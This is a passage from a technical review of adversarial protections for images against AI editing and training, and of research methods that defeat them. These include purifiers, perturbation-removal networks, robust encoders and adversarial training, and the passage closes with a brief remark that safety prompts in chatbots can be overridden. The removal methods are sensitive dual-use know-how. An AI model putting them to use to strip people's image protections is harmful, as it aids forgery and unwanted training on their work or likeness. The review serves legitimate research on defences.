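where L is the damage to the edit and the second term penalizes a steep slope. TDAE also adjusts the prompt's embedding at intervals until the edit works again, and then improves the perturbation against the adjusted prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3, this lowered the PSNR of the transferred protections by 0.7 to 1.3 decibels. One decibel is a 26% increase in the squared difference between two edits, which is a real gain but a modest one. TDAE also did little against the commercial editors that Nasery and colleagues tested.

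*BlurGuard* reports a more favourable result. Its perturbations, computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a budget of 16/255, outperformed PhotoGuard on every score when tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. They also affected SimSwap, a face-swapping tool that isn't a diffusion model. But PhotoGuard is a weak baseline for transfer, and BlurGuard did no better than TDAE on the commercial editors.

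### Changing the editor and cleaning the picture

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (March 2026) takes as its central assumption that the remover's model differs from the protector's. The remover has neither the original picture nor the protection tool, but can purify the picture first and then use any editor. The remover might be an ordinary user whose app happens to run a different model.

The team built two purifiers, both trained on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with added random noise:

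- VAE-Trans retrains the editor's encoder so that a noisy picture gets the same latent as the clean one. The decoder stays as it was.
- EditorClean adapts a FLUX model that fills in missing areas. The model receives a noisy picture on the left and learns to draw the same scene without noise on the right. To clean a protected picture, the remover adds some noise and runs it through the model, which takes about a minute.

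Training EditorClean took about four hours on one consumer graphics card. The main test used 42 pictures, mostly celebrity portraits, with ten instructions and five masks each, or 2,100 edits. The team computed six protections on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a budget of 16/255, then edited the pictures with that model and Stable Diffusion 2.0. The table gives the PSNR between each edit and the edit of the untouched picture, so here a high number means the protection failed.

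| Protection | 1.5, not purified | 2.0, not purified | 1.5, after EditorClean | 2.0, after EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 15.09 | 18.53 | 18.31 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 13.87 | 19.35 | 18.97 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 15.32 | 19.32 | 19.12 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 14.18 | 17.87 | 17.52 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 14.20 | 17.52 | 17.16 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 15.66 | 19.14 | 18.88 |
| No protection | identical | identical | 19.58 | 19.28 |

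Purification changes a picture even when there is no protection to remove. In the last row, edits of unprotected pictures scored 19.58 after EditorClean, so a remover could expect at most that score for protected pictures.

Switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0 didn't help the remover on this measure. The average for unpurified pictures fell from 15.0 to 14.7, slightly in the protector's favour. This is not very surprising, because the two versions have different text encoders but essentially the same image encoder. On FID, which compares whole sets of images, the switch did help the remover, by 3% to 14%. Purification raised the average on version 1.5 from 15.0 to 18.6, closing 79% of the gap to purified clean pictures, and it closed the same share on version 2.0.

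Some protection survived purification, leaving pictures protected by PhotoGuard about two decibels below purified clean pictures and those protected by Mist 1.7 decibels below. At the less visible budget of 8/255, all six protections ended up within 0.2 decibels of the purified clean pictures. EditorClean also restored personalization at that budget. After DreamBooth training on protected pictures, a checker recognized the right kind of subject in 24% of images for PhotoGuard and 35% for Mist. After purification, the rate was 61% for both, the same as for purified clean pictures.

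The team attributes EditorClean's success partly to its architecture, since a transformer responds to different features than the U-Net that the protections target. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. GrIDPure, which the team considers closer to the older editors, left a smaller average gap between protected and clean pictures than EditorClean did (0.25 decibels against 0.96). But GrIDPure also damages every picture more, which makes all its results alike, so the smaller gap doesn't refute the explanation. A fairer test would train a Stable Diffusion U-Net with the EditorClean recipe and compare the two.

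The team also recomputed three of the protections directly on Step1X-Edit to test whether transformer editors are immune. Edits of the protected pictures were badly distorted, with PSNR between 17.7 and 20.1, which shows that they aren't. EditorClean raised PSNR to about 22.6 to 23.0, so running two different transformers one after the other was enough to remove much of the protection.

The team's only evidence about changing the architecture without purification is example pictures. The team gave pictures protected with perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 directly to Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. All five edited the protected pictures of a kitten and a cartoon girl about as well as the clean versions. Two examples wouldn't prove much by themselves, but they are consistent with Nasery and colleagues' much larger test.

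### New instructions and new random seeds

Even if the protector knows which editor will be used, they can't know what instructions it will be given. Someone might ask it to add a beard or change the background to a beach. Each edit also starts from random noise, set by a seed, and different seeds give different results.

PhotoGuard's full version is computed with a single prompt, and its protection depends heavily on the remover using the same one. In Gu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3, it changed edits by 0.395 on LPIPS when the remover used the protector's prompt and by 0.299 with other prompts, barely above the 0.280 for random noise.

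SPIN, published in October 2026, tries to avoid this dependence without working through the full edit. It relies on a shortcut for guessing the final picture from an early stage. In Stable Diffusion 3, a partly noisy latent is a mixture

z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

where z₀ is the clean latent, ε is random noise and t runs from 1 (all noise) to 0. The model predicts v, the difference ε − z₀. Subtracting t · v from z_t therefore gives an estimate of z₀ in a single step. If one entry of z₀ is 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.8, then z_t is −0.4 and v is −3, and −0.4 + 2.4 gives back 2. A real model can't predict v exactly, so early estimates are crude, but they indicate roughly where the edit is heading.

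The search works as follows:

1. Edit the clean picture once, and keep the final latent as a reference.
2. Begin the same edit on the protected picture, and stop very early.
3. Add four different draws of random noise, which gives four slightly different continuations.
4. Estimate the clean latent for each continuation in one step.
5. Change the pixels to increase the average distance between the four estimates and the reference, and go back to step 2.

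The distance is one minus the cosine similarity. Twenty rounds took 16 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 311 seconds for PhotoGuard's full version. Gu and colleagues hoped that disrupting several continuations at once would also disrupt the paths that other instructions lead to.

The SPIN evaluation used 500 pictures with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each picture was edited with the original instruction and five new ones, always with new seeds. An edit counted as a failure only if two AI judges agreed. On Stable Diffusion 3, SPIN made 90% of edits fail with the original instruction and 85% with new ones, compared with 84% and 69% for the best older methods. On InstructPix2Pix, SPIN reached 94% and 91%, compared with 91% and 85% for the best older methods.

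These rates probably overstate the protection, because Gu and colleagues don't report how often edits of unprotected pictures failed. PhotoGuard's encoder version doesn't use an instruction, yet its success rate on Stable Diffusion 3 rose from 58% to 67% when the instructions changed, most likely because the new instructions were harder and the editor failed more often regardless of protection. On InstructPix2Pix, every method scored between 79% and 91% with new instructions, which also suggests that this old editor often fails regardless of protection.

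SPIN's lead is smaller on the other measures. On Stable Diffusion 3 with the original instruction, its PSNR was 11.2, against 13.5 for the best older method. With new instructions, the figures were 14.0 and 14.4. On InstructPix2Pix with new instructions, PhotoGuard's simple encoder attack nearly matched SPIN (14.4 against 14.1). An attack on the encoder damages the picture before the instruction has any influence, which would explain why it loses little when the instruction changes.

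Most of SPIN's effect comes from the one-step estimate. With new instructions on Stable Diffusion 3, using four continuations instead of one lowered PSNR from 14.6 to 14.0 (lower is better here) and left LPIPS unchanged at 0.570. PSNR fell more on InstructPix2Pix, from 15.5 to 14.1.

Gu and colleagues computed SPIN perturbations separately for each of their two editors and tested each perturbation only on the editor it was computed for. Their results are good evidence that one perturbation can work across many instructions and seeds, but they don't show whether it would work on other editors.

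### Attacking the attention of transformer editors

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, designed a protection specifically for the newer editors. Many older tools try to raise the model's prediction error, and they first tried this on FLUX Kontext. This left mild blur and odd lighting, but the person remained recognizable. On one set of faces, likeness to the real person fell only from 0.78 to 0.60.

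Shen and colleagues then looked at how the photograph influences the result. A transformer divides the instruction, the photograph and the new picture into small units called tokens. For each token, attention weights that add up to 1 determine how much information it takes from every other token. When they cut the connections from the new picture to the photograph by hand, the model generated a picture from the instruction alone.

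DeContext searches for a perturbation that has nearly the same effect. It maximizes

1 − r

where r is the average share of attention that tokens of the new picture give to tokens of the photograph. Because the photograph has most of its influence early, the search uses only the noisiest stages of the edit and the first 25 or so of the model's 38 later blocks. Each of its 800 steps draws a random seed and one of 60 instructions. Likeness fell to 0.16 on the same faces, and the editor still produced realistic pictures, but of somebody else. Halving the perturbation budget raised the likeness to 0.40.

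The results for other instructions look more general than they are because the test overlaps with the pool of instructions. "Add glasses to this person" is in both, and other test instructions closely resemble ones in the pool. Likeness fell by half, from 0.72 to 0.36, for the request least like anything in the pool, which was to have the person look at a mirror. It fell by 72% to 88% for the other three edits in that test. DeContext also did little against an instruction to turn a picture into a mountain hiking scene. Shen and colleagues explain that the editor's attention to the photograph is already low in such cases, so DeContext has little to suppress.

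The method also cut likeness by about 80% on Step1X-Edit, but Shen and colleagues computed new perturbations on that model. This shows that attention is a weak point of at least two transformer editors, but not that a photograph protected against one is safe from the other. They leave transfer to unknown editors for future work.

### Whether many surrogates could cover future models

In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective methods, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that a new prompt, mask or seed doesn't count as a new model. They list 34 tools against AI editing and related misuse. By their grading, nine were tested only on the model used to compute the perturbation, 17 were tested on models with shared parts or a known common origin, and only eight had evidence from unrelated models. TDAE is in the middle group, despite its purpose.

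A protector could avoid relying on a surrogate by querying the remover's editor directly and keeping the changes that disrupt it. Nasery and colleagues estimate that this would cost over $50 per picture on a commercial editor, with each query taking 15 to 30 seconds. The protection would also work against only that editor.

It is more practical to compute one perturbation against many surrogates at once. In the linear model, if m surrogates have unrelated random weights, a perturbation computed on their sum keeps about 1/√m of its full effect on each. The effect falls to about half with four surrogates and a quarter with 16, and a seventeenth unrelated model is still unaffected. But if all the models share some features, the contributions from those features add up while the rest cancel out, so the perturbation concentrates on the shared features. Adding surrogates helps against a future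 model only to the extent that it shares those features.

There is some evidence that training perturbations against several models helps them transfer to unseen ones. *RAPID* (2026) protects the output of image-generation services, so that competitors can't use it to train copies of the model. Its perturbations transferred poorly to models with very different encoders when they were trained against one surrogate, but much better when they were trained against several encoders. MIRAGE used eight public models to make perturbations that also worked on three companies' private filters. However, those filters only classify pictures as allowed or forbidden, and getting a picture rejected is much easier than ruining an edit.

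Although LowKey, an older face cloak, was computed on four networks, it failed against a fine-tuned version of CLIP, which was trained differently. But Park and colleagues' protective diffusion model had some effect on SDXL, which uses a different encoder, so some transfer to a new encoder is possible.

A convincing test would leave out a whole family of models, including its encoder, rather than just one version. Researchers could compute perturbations on 2, 4, 8 and 16 surrogates released before a certain date, then test them unchanged on editors released afterwards. They would also need to make the same edits to unprotected pictures and pictures with random noise, because a modern editor's results vary and an old one often fails. If protection against the omitted family kept improving as they added surrogates, that would be good evidence that the approach can work against future models.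 If it improved only against relatives of the surrogates, every new architecture would leave already published pictures exposed.

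## Whether an attacker who trains against the protection defeats it

An attacker can train a program to find and remove the perturbation, or use robust training so that the perturbation hardly affects the final model. Removal programs work well against Nightshade and probably Glaze, because anyone can make as many protected pictures as they like to train on. Robust training restores most of the accuracy that older unlearnable examples take away, though some designs from 2026 resist it better.

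### Learning the pattern from the tool's own output

A public protection tool gives the remover an ideal training set. The remover runs a clean picture through the tool and subtracts the original from the result, which leaves the exact perturbation. After a few thousand pictures, the remover has a large set of protected inputs with the correct answer for each. (Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used the same kind of access to train face networks that resisted Fawkes and LowKey.)

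*GLEAN* (2024) describes a removal model trained on the output of Glaze 2.1, the version that Glaze's developers had released to resist noisy upscaling, and reports promising results. The best-known program of this kind is LightShed, from Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. Most autoencoders learn to rebuild the picture, but this one learns to draw only the perturbation. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the method roughly like this:

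1. Run pictures through the public tools to get protected examples.
2. Train the encoder to suppress the content of each picture, and the decoder to reconstruct the perturbation.
3. Give the trained network a new picture, and compute the entropy of the perturbation it draws.
4. If the entropy is above a threshold, treat the picture as protected and subtract the drawn perturbation from it.

Entropy measures how varied a set of values is. It is

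H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of entries that have the value k. If the network draws a blank map, every entry is 0 and the entropy is 0 bits. If half of the entries are +8 and half are −8, it is 1 bit, and if 16 values are equally common, it is 4 bits. A clean picture should produce a nearly blank map, so a high entropy suggests that the network has found something.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed recognized 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The lack of false alarms matters for a company with a billion pictures, because Nightshade's developers had argued that filters would throw away too much clean data. Even if a test of 10,000 clean pictures produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 0.03%, or 300,000 pictures in a billion. But a false alarm does little harm here, since the company only subtracts a faint pattern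 and keeps the picture.

LightShed also works against Glaze, and a single trained model can recognize the output of several tools. According to Martin and colleagues, it reconstructs perturbations accurately even when a picture has been protected with two tools or moderately processed afterwards. This is good evidence that different tools leave similar traces, but weaker evidence about a tool designed entirely differently, because the network learns only from the tools its developers chose.

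Subtraction has an advantage over regeneration, which may lose the artist's own detail. If the estimate is exact, subtraction gives back the original. If it isn't, the remover ends up with

*x* + δ − δ̂

where δ̂ is the estimate, so any mistake stays in the picture as a new pattern. That may explain LightShed's poor result in the user study on Mist by Pleimling and colleagues, where it apparently did visible damage to the pictures.

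The LightShed project page offers the code only by email request and only for research, so a forger can't simply download it. Rebuilding it takes some skill, but the protection tools are still free, and the published paper describes how to use them to do it.

### Why the patterns are learnable

Martin and colleagues examined why the perturbations made by Glaze and Nightshade are so much easier to learn than pure random noise, which no one could predict better after studying 10,000 examples. They looked at how a detection and removal model represents protected pictures internally, and separately at the perturbations themselves, including their frequencies.

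They found that the perturbations closely follow the content of the picture. Both tools concentrate the perturbation's energy along the frequency directions that already dominate the picture, whereas random noise would spread it evenly. In a picture of a fence, for example, where the strongest patterns run across the upright boards, much of the perturbation would probably run the same way. Inside the detection model, protected pictures were grouped first by subject, then by protection tool within each subject. The network can therefore use the visible content to estimate much of the perturbation.

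This isn't surprising, because the tools start from the picture and search for the changes that most affect a fixed surrogate model. Similar areas of brushwork therefore tend to get similar changes.

Martin and colleagues found that applying Glaze and Nightshade one after the other made the structure easier to detect.

### Whether varied or secret patterns would help

A tool could deliberately vary its perturbations. One picture probably has many that work about equally well, so the tool could pick one at random, or use a secret number for each artist, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested for face cloaks.

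Varying the patterns would probably do little to prevent detection, since it didn't help Fawkes. A detector only needs to learn what the patterns have in common. Subtracting a pattern is harder because the remover needs the specific pattern added to that picture. If the pattern depends on a secret number as well as on the picture's content, the remover can't work it out from the content alone.

The remover has the protected picture, though, and part of the pattern is visible in it. Ordinary denoising programs remove random noise that is new to them by relying on what skin or sky normally looks like. Random patterns would therefore make LightShed's task more like ordinary denoising, which noisy upscaling already does well.

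A secret number also has to change the pattern a great deal, because an attacker can run the public tool with thousands of numbers and train on all the results. The developers could keep the tool on their own server, but the attacker could still upload pictures and download the protected versions. Limiting uploads would slow this down but would also inconvenience artists with large portfolios.

A useful perturbation can be only so random, because the protector has to favour directions that affect the encoder. If the encoder is public, the remover can calculate those directions too. Martin and colleagues found that detectability depends on the combination of entropy, placement and frequency, which suggests that making a pattern more random isn't enough by itself. A convincing test would train a remover on perturbations made with many secret numbers, then try it on perturbations made with new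 ones.

### Encoders that ignore perturbations

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder to resist perturbations in general. Their method, SRL-VAE, uses no protected pictures and no protection tool. It repeats two steps:

1. For each training picture, run PGD for ten steps to find a perturbation that makes the decoded picture as different as possible from the original.
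2. Adjust the encoder so that the perturbed picture decodes to something close to the original after all.

The second step minimizes

d( D(E(*x* + δ)), *x* ) + α · L_orig

where E and D are the encoder and decoder, and d combines the pixel-by-pixel difference with LPIPS. L_orig measures how far the new encoder's output for the clean picture has moved from the old encoder's output. This term keeps the latents familiar, so the existing denoiser and decoder still work. A smaller α gives more resistance to perturbations and less fidelity to the old encoder.

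Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Lee and colleagues then used the same prompts to edit 100 pictures with and without protection. The table gives the FID between the two sets of edits. A lower FID means that the protection changed the edits less.

| Protection | Original encoder | SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
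| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

The improvement is large, especially for PhotoGuard, which attacks the encoder most directly. It is unclear how much protection remained, because FID is unreliable for sets of only 100 pictures and the comparison doesn't include pictures with ordinary random noise, which would also change the edits a little.

Lee and colleagues also trained image generators on data that included Nightshade pictures. A small share of poisoned pictures corrupted a concept when the generator used the original encoder, but the attack rarely succeeded with SRL-VAE. This held even when they raised the poison's perturbation budget to 15/255, well beyond what its encoder had trained on.

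Clean pictures survived encoding and decoding about as well with the new encoder as with the old one. They were slightly closer to the originals in pixel values (a PSNR of 24.5 decibels, against 23.7) but slightly further away on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference (0.15, against 0.14).

A company that retrains its encoder once can use it on every picture it scrapes, without cleaning each one or detecting which are protected. This undermines the hope that the cost of cleaning each picture will deter large companies. A protector who obtained the new encoder could compute fresh perturbations against it, but the company can prevent this by keeping the encoder private.

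### Why unlearnable examples work

Unlearnable examples are meant to spoil a whole training set. Most research on them uses image classifiers and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. Random guessing gets 10% of new photographs right, so a protector wants to bring a model's accuracy down towards 10%.

The usual explanation is that the perturbation gives the network a shortcut. Suppose every ship picture contains one faint pattern and every cat picture another. A network can learn to label all the training pictures correctly from the patterns alone. Its loss is then close to zero, so further training does little to teach it what ships or cats look like. New photographs don't contain the patterns, so the network fails on them.

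The first well-known method, error-minimizing noise (EM), creates shortcuts by searching for the perturbation that makes the training loss as *low* as possible. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) introduces a more direct method, PIL, which uses a simple linear classifier as the surrogate. PIL searches for a perturbation that lets the classifier predict the correct label from the perturbation alone, while making the rest of the picture uninformative to that classifier. It took 41 seconds to protect all of CIFAR-10, compared with about 15 hours for REM, an older method.

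Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut explanation by adding randomly chosen perturbations from the training set to clean test photographs. For example, a photograph of a ship might get a perturbation from the cat class. The network trained on PIL data chose the perturbation's label 96.4% of the time, so it had learned almost nothing except the perturbations.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that simple shortcuts can't fully explain how unlearnable examples work. Some effective perturbations are no easier for a linear classifier to separate than clean pictures are. One such method cut a deep network's accuracy from 94% to 17% but had no effect on a two-layer network, which scored about 56% with or without it. They propose that unlearnable examples work by reducing the mutual information between the features of clean and protected pictures, meaning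 how much one set of features reveals about the other. Across the methods they tested, bigger reductions generally went with bigger losses of accuracy. But the two explanations may describe the same thing, since a network that relies on the added patterns will produce features that reveal little about the clean picture.

### What adversarial training does to the shortcut

In adversarial training, the remover perturbs each picture again before every update, in whatever way raises the network's loss the most. The network then trains on the result. Formally, the remover looks for the weights θ that minimize the average of

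max L( f_θ(*x* + δ + η), *y* ) over η, with no entry of η larger than r

Here δ is the protector's perturbation, η is the remover's, *y* is the correct label and r is the radius, the largest change the remover allows.

If r is at least as large as the protector's budget, η can equal −δ, which restores the clean picture. The worst-case loss, which the remover minimizes, is therefore at least as high as the loss on the clean picture. So if the remover gets the worst-case loss low, the network must also do well on the clean training pictures.

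The radius matters because a small one leaves part of the protection in place. Suppose the protector raises a group of pixels by 8 levels in every ship image and lowers it by 8 in every cat image. With a radius of 8, the remover can undo both changes, and the network loses the shortcut for telling ships from cats. With a radius of 2, the pixels are still raised by at least 6 in ships and lowered by at least 6 in cats, so the network can keep using the shortcut.

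Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of networks trained on clean data, PIL data and REM data. REM is designed to withstand adversarial training, so it computes its perturbations against an adversarially trained surrogate. PIL and REM both had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Radius of adversarial training | Clean data | PIL | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 91.45% | 12.87% | 23.24% |
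| 2/255 | 88.31% | 78.15% | 29.01% |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 83.36% | 42.84% |
| 8/255 | 80.59% | 79.25% | 82.67% |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 58.23% | 62.88% |

Compared with training on clean data in the same way, PIL lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at a radius of 2/255 but by only 1.3 points at 8/255. REM behaved much more like the example with ships and cats, still giving strong protection at 2/255 and 4/255 but none at 8/255.

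Comparing networks trained with the same radius shows how much effect the perturbation still has, but it understates what the remover has lost. Someone with clean data would have used ordinary training, which reached 91.45% accuracy, while the best result from PIL data was 83.36%. Adversarial training also takes far longer. Liu and colleagues used seven PGD steps before each update, so they needed about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. They call this extra computation "a practical victory" for PIL.

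PIL may still be useful as a deterrent, particularly since it takes the protector less than a minute. But a model with 83% accuracy has clearly learned a great deal from data that should have been unlearnable. Liu and colleagues concede that there will always be some way to learn from the pictures, because the visual features are still in them.

### Cheaper ways to recover the data

The remover often doesn't need adversarial training. Liu and colleagues defeated EM by converting the pictures to greyscale, apparently because its shortcut depended on colour. Networks trained on greyscale EM data scored 89.2%, compared with 88.8% for those trained on greyscale clean data.

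Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, including their own, MI-UE, which pulls the features of pictures in the same class close together and pushes different classes apart. According to their theory, this should lower the mutual information. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and after four countermeasures. The last column is for D-VAE, an autoencoder designed to separate such perturbations from pictures.

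| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, 8/255 | JPEG, quality 30 | Diffusion purification | D-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 93.3% |
| EM | 24.2% | 84.6% | 86.3% | 86.6% | 91.4% |
| REM | 22.9% | 86.0% | 85.2% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| MI-UE | 10.0% | 70.6% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 84.9% |

MI-UE resisted adversarial training better than any other method in the comparison. At a radius of 8/255, it kept accuracy 14.5 points below the level for clean data, and at 6/255 the gap was 42 points (45.6% against 87.5%). But the remover can use JPEG compression instead, which brought accuracy back to 85%. JPEG was less effective in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the same quality setting gave only 71% for EM and 58% for PIL, so adversarial training was still the better choice for PIL.

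The remover's best countermeasure reached 86.2% accuracy on MI-UE data, about eight points below ordinary training on clean data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the newest countermeasures remain a problem for all such methods.

### Adding a tint

The strongest recent result for the protector comes from *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DUNE, adds a fine pattern and a slight tint to each picture. The pattern stays within the usual limit of 8/255 and moves the picture's features towards those of a wrong class. The tint shifts all the red, green and blue values by fixed amounts, which are the same for every picture in a class.

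Models adversarially trained on DUNE-protected data reached only 25.0% accuracy, compared with 32% to 85% for data protected by twelve older methods. JPEG compression, which defeated nearly all of the older methods, resulted in 28.9% accuracy against DUNE.

The tint accounts for most of this resistance. When Wang and colleagues left it out, accuracy rose to 77.5% with adversarial training and 80.7% with JPEG compression. A tint has no fine detail for JPEG to remove. It is also exempt from the 8/255 budget, though the search penalizes it if the picture differs too much from the original on PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. The PSNR limit of 20 decibels would by itself allow a typical change of about 25 levels, but the other two limits may keep the tint smaller. A remover with a radius of 8 levels can't fully cancel a larger shift. Part of DUNE's advantage may therefore come from making bigger changes than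 its rivals, although people notice an even tint less than a speckle of the same size.

Other countermeasures worked better. One diffusion purifier raised accuracy to 57.5%, and evening out each picture's colour channels and then applying JPEG raised it to 68.0%. Clean data would have given 80% to 90% under the usual countermeasures, so a good deal of protection remained.

A remover who knows about the tint might do better still. The tint is the same throughout a class, and the remover has the labels, so comparing the classes' average colours should reveal much of it. The remover could then correct the colours and use adversarial training against the fine pattern. Wang and colleagues combined adversarial training with random colour shifts, with limited success. But random shifts blur the tint without removing it, so this result doesn't rule out correcting the colours directly.

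### What "provable" covers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, set out to replace trial and error with a guarantee. They use the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given kind of data. If 70% of the pictures with certain features show cats and 30% show dogs, even the best classifier will be wrong about 30% of them. Averaged over all pictures, the Bayes error is

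E[ 1 − max p(*c* | *x*) ] over classes *c*

where p(*c* | *x*) is the probability that picture *x* belongs to class *c*.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them from the other pictures in the dataset. If the pictures most similar to *x* are mostly cats, they assign *x* a high probability of being a cat. They then use a gradient search, much like PGD, to move pictures of different classes closer together within a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, this raised the estimated Bayes error from 5.7% to 24.5%.

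Ordinary training on the protected data gave an accuracy of 28.1%, and adversarial training gave 74.5%. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data, to 80.6% in experiments by Liu's team and 85.1% in those by Zhu's, both at a radius of 8/255. Compared with those figures, the perturbation itself lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, though this comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ. Zhang and colleagues describe 74.5% as 21.5% lower than training on the original examples, and say this makes the model largely unusable. But they appear to have used ordinary training on the original examples, which gave about 95%. The method is clearly less resistant to adversarial training than their comparison implies.

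The guarantee is also much narrower than the title suggests. The theorem shows only that, if the search takes small enough steps, it won't lower the *estimated* Bayes error. It doesn't guarantee that the estimate will rise.

A further result says that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the dataset grows. The bound on its error includes the term

C₁ / ( √n · σ^(d/2) )

where n is the number of pictures, d is the number of features, σ sets how close two pictures must be to count as similar, and C₁ is an unknown constant. With 50,000 pictures, 512 features and σ = 0.9, this term is about two billion times C₁. The Bayes error itself is always between 0 and 1, so the bound says almost nothing about a dataset like CIFAR-10 at that setting.

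Even an exact calculation would leave a gap in the argument, because the Bayes error of the protected pictures limits only how well a classifier can label protected pictures. The remover wants to label clean pictures, which the protection does not make harder to tell apart. The theorem does not rule out training a classifier that works on clean pictures, and adversarial training partly succeeded in doing so.

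### Datasets with some clean pictures

The method by Zhang and colleagues has an advantage when only part of a dataset is protected. A model trained on just a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.2% accuracy. Adding the other half with EM perturbations raised accuracy to 92.5%, while adding it with Zhang and colleagues' perturbations lowered it to 69.7%. A company that could detect such pictures would therefore do better to discard them, which is what an artist who wants a do-not-train mark would hope for.

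Most unlearnable examples only deprive a network of information. When Liu and colleagues perturbed 90% of the training pictures with each of eight methods, accuracy was still between 70% and 82%. They found that, after a few rounds of training, clean and perturbed pictures push the network's weights in almost unrelated directions, so the perturbed ones neither help nor hinder learning from the clean ones. The perturbations may still be useful, because when only one class was perturbed, most of the damage fell on that class. Somebody would want that if the class were pictures of their own face.

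### Models that learn several tasks

A shortcut to the right label helps a network only if the label is all it has to predict. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained models on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes annotated for many tasks. Each model used one shared underlying network to name the type of scene, estimate depth, find key points and divide the picture into regions.

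Unlearnable examples barely affected these models, whose scores were close to those of models trained on clean pictures. The differences were about as small as those from random noise. The models even predicted scene labels nearly as well as models trained on clean pictures, although unlearnable examples normally spoil this kind of task. EM perturbations that Ye and colleagues computed for the combined loss of all the tasks also had little effect.

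This is probably because a pattern that marks an image as "kitchen" contains no information about how far away each part of the kitchen is. To estimate depth, the network has to learn real features, which it can then also use to predict the scene label. Ye and colleagues add that the tasks push the same weights in different directions, which makes it hard for one perturbation to block all the tasks.

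They also argue that stronger architectures are harder to protect against, but the evidence is mixed. Their argument relies on their own measure, which counts how many of a model's parameters still strongly affect the loss. By that measure, EM failed completely against a vision transformer, a newer type of network. But in tests by Zhu and colleagues, a vision transformer trained on EM data reached only 27% accuracy, compared with 91% on clean data.

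The result for several tasks is more worrying for people who want to keep their pictures out of large AI models. They can't know what a company will train its model to do, and an image generator has to learn to draw the whole picture, so a shortcut to a single label is little help to it. Nightshade avoids this problem by giving the model wrong features to learn, but LightShed removes Nightshade's perturbations, and they have little effect on SRL-VAE.

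## Protective inputs that help a model behave correctly

The methods behind cloaks can also produce inputs that help a model behave correctly, such as a sticker that makes an object easier to recognize or a prompt that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. These protections are harder to remove when the person who adds them is also the last to handle the input, as the operator of a hosted chatbot is, though an adversary may still be able to override them.

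An attacker can remove a protection, so that the model receives something close to the original input, or override it by leaving it in place and adding further input that outweighs it. A forger with a cloaked photograph usually needs to remove the protection, because the forgery depends on the person's real likeness. An attacker who only wants the model to make a mistake can do either.

### Patterns that make objects easier to recognize

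Three years before PhotoGuard, its lead developer, Hadi Salman, worked on the opposite problem. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, designed patterns that help a classifier recognize an object. Their method reverses the usual attack and searches for the change that lowers the model's loss the most:

minimize L( f(*x* + δ), *y* ) over δ

Here *y* is the correct label. A designer rarely controls every pixel that a camera will record, but often controls the surface of the object. Salman and colleagues therefore made printable patches, one for each kind of object:

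1. Take a training photograph with a known label, such as "tiger".
2. Paste the tiger patch onto it at a random position, size and angle.
3. Compute the gradient for the patch, and change the patch to lower the classifier's loss.
4. Repeat with other photographs of tigers.

For three-dimensional objects, they optimized the whole surface in a similar way, rendering the object in random poses against random backgrounds.

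The patches still worked well when the images were corrupted. The team added them to photographs from the ImageNet dataset and then degraded the photographs in 15 ways. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 31.7 percentage points on average, although the team hadn't used any of these corruptions to make the patches. QR codes in the same photographs did much worse. In a flight simulator, a drone also landed more reliably on a pad with an optimized surface than on an ordinary one, including in bad weather.

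The team then taped printed patches to four real objects and photographed each from 18 angles. The classifier recognized a toy racing car in 22% of the photographs without a patch and 83% with one. Recognition of a toy plane, a coffee pot and an eggnog container rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, or three to four photographs per object.

These gains may come largely from the classifier recognizing the patch instead of the object. Whoever attaches the tiger patch already knows that the object is a tiger, and Salman and colleagues admit that a designer who controlled every pixel could write the label into the picture. This is not a problem for a landing pad, which always carries the right pattern, but a classifier that relies on patches would probably also mislabel an object that carries the wrong one. Salman and colleagues tested the patches against fog and snow, but did not test what happens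 when someone removes a patch or adds another.

### Strengthening a picture before somebody tampers with it

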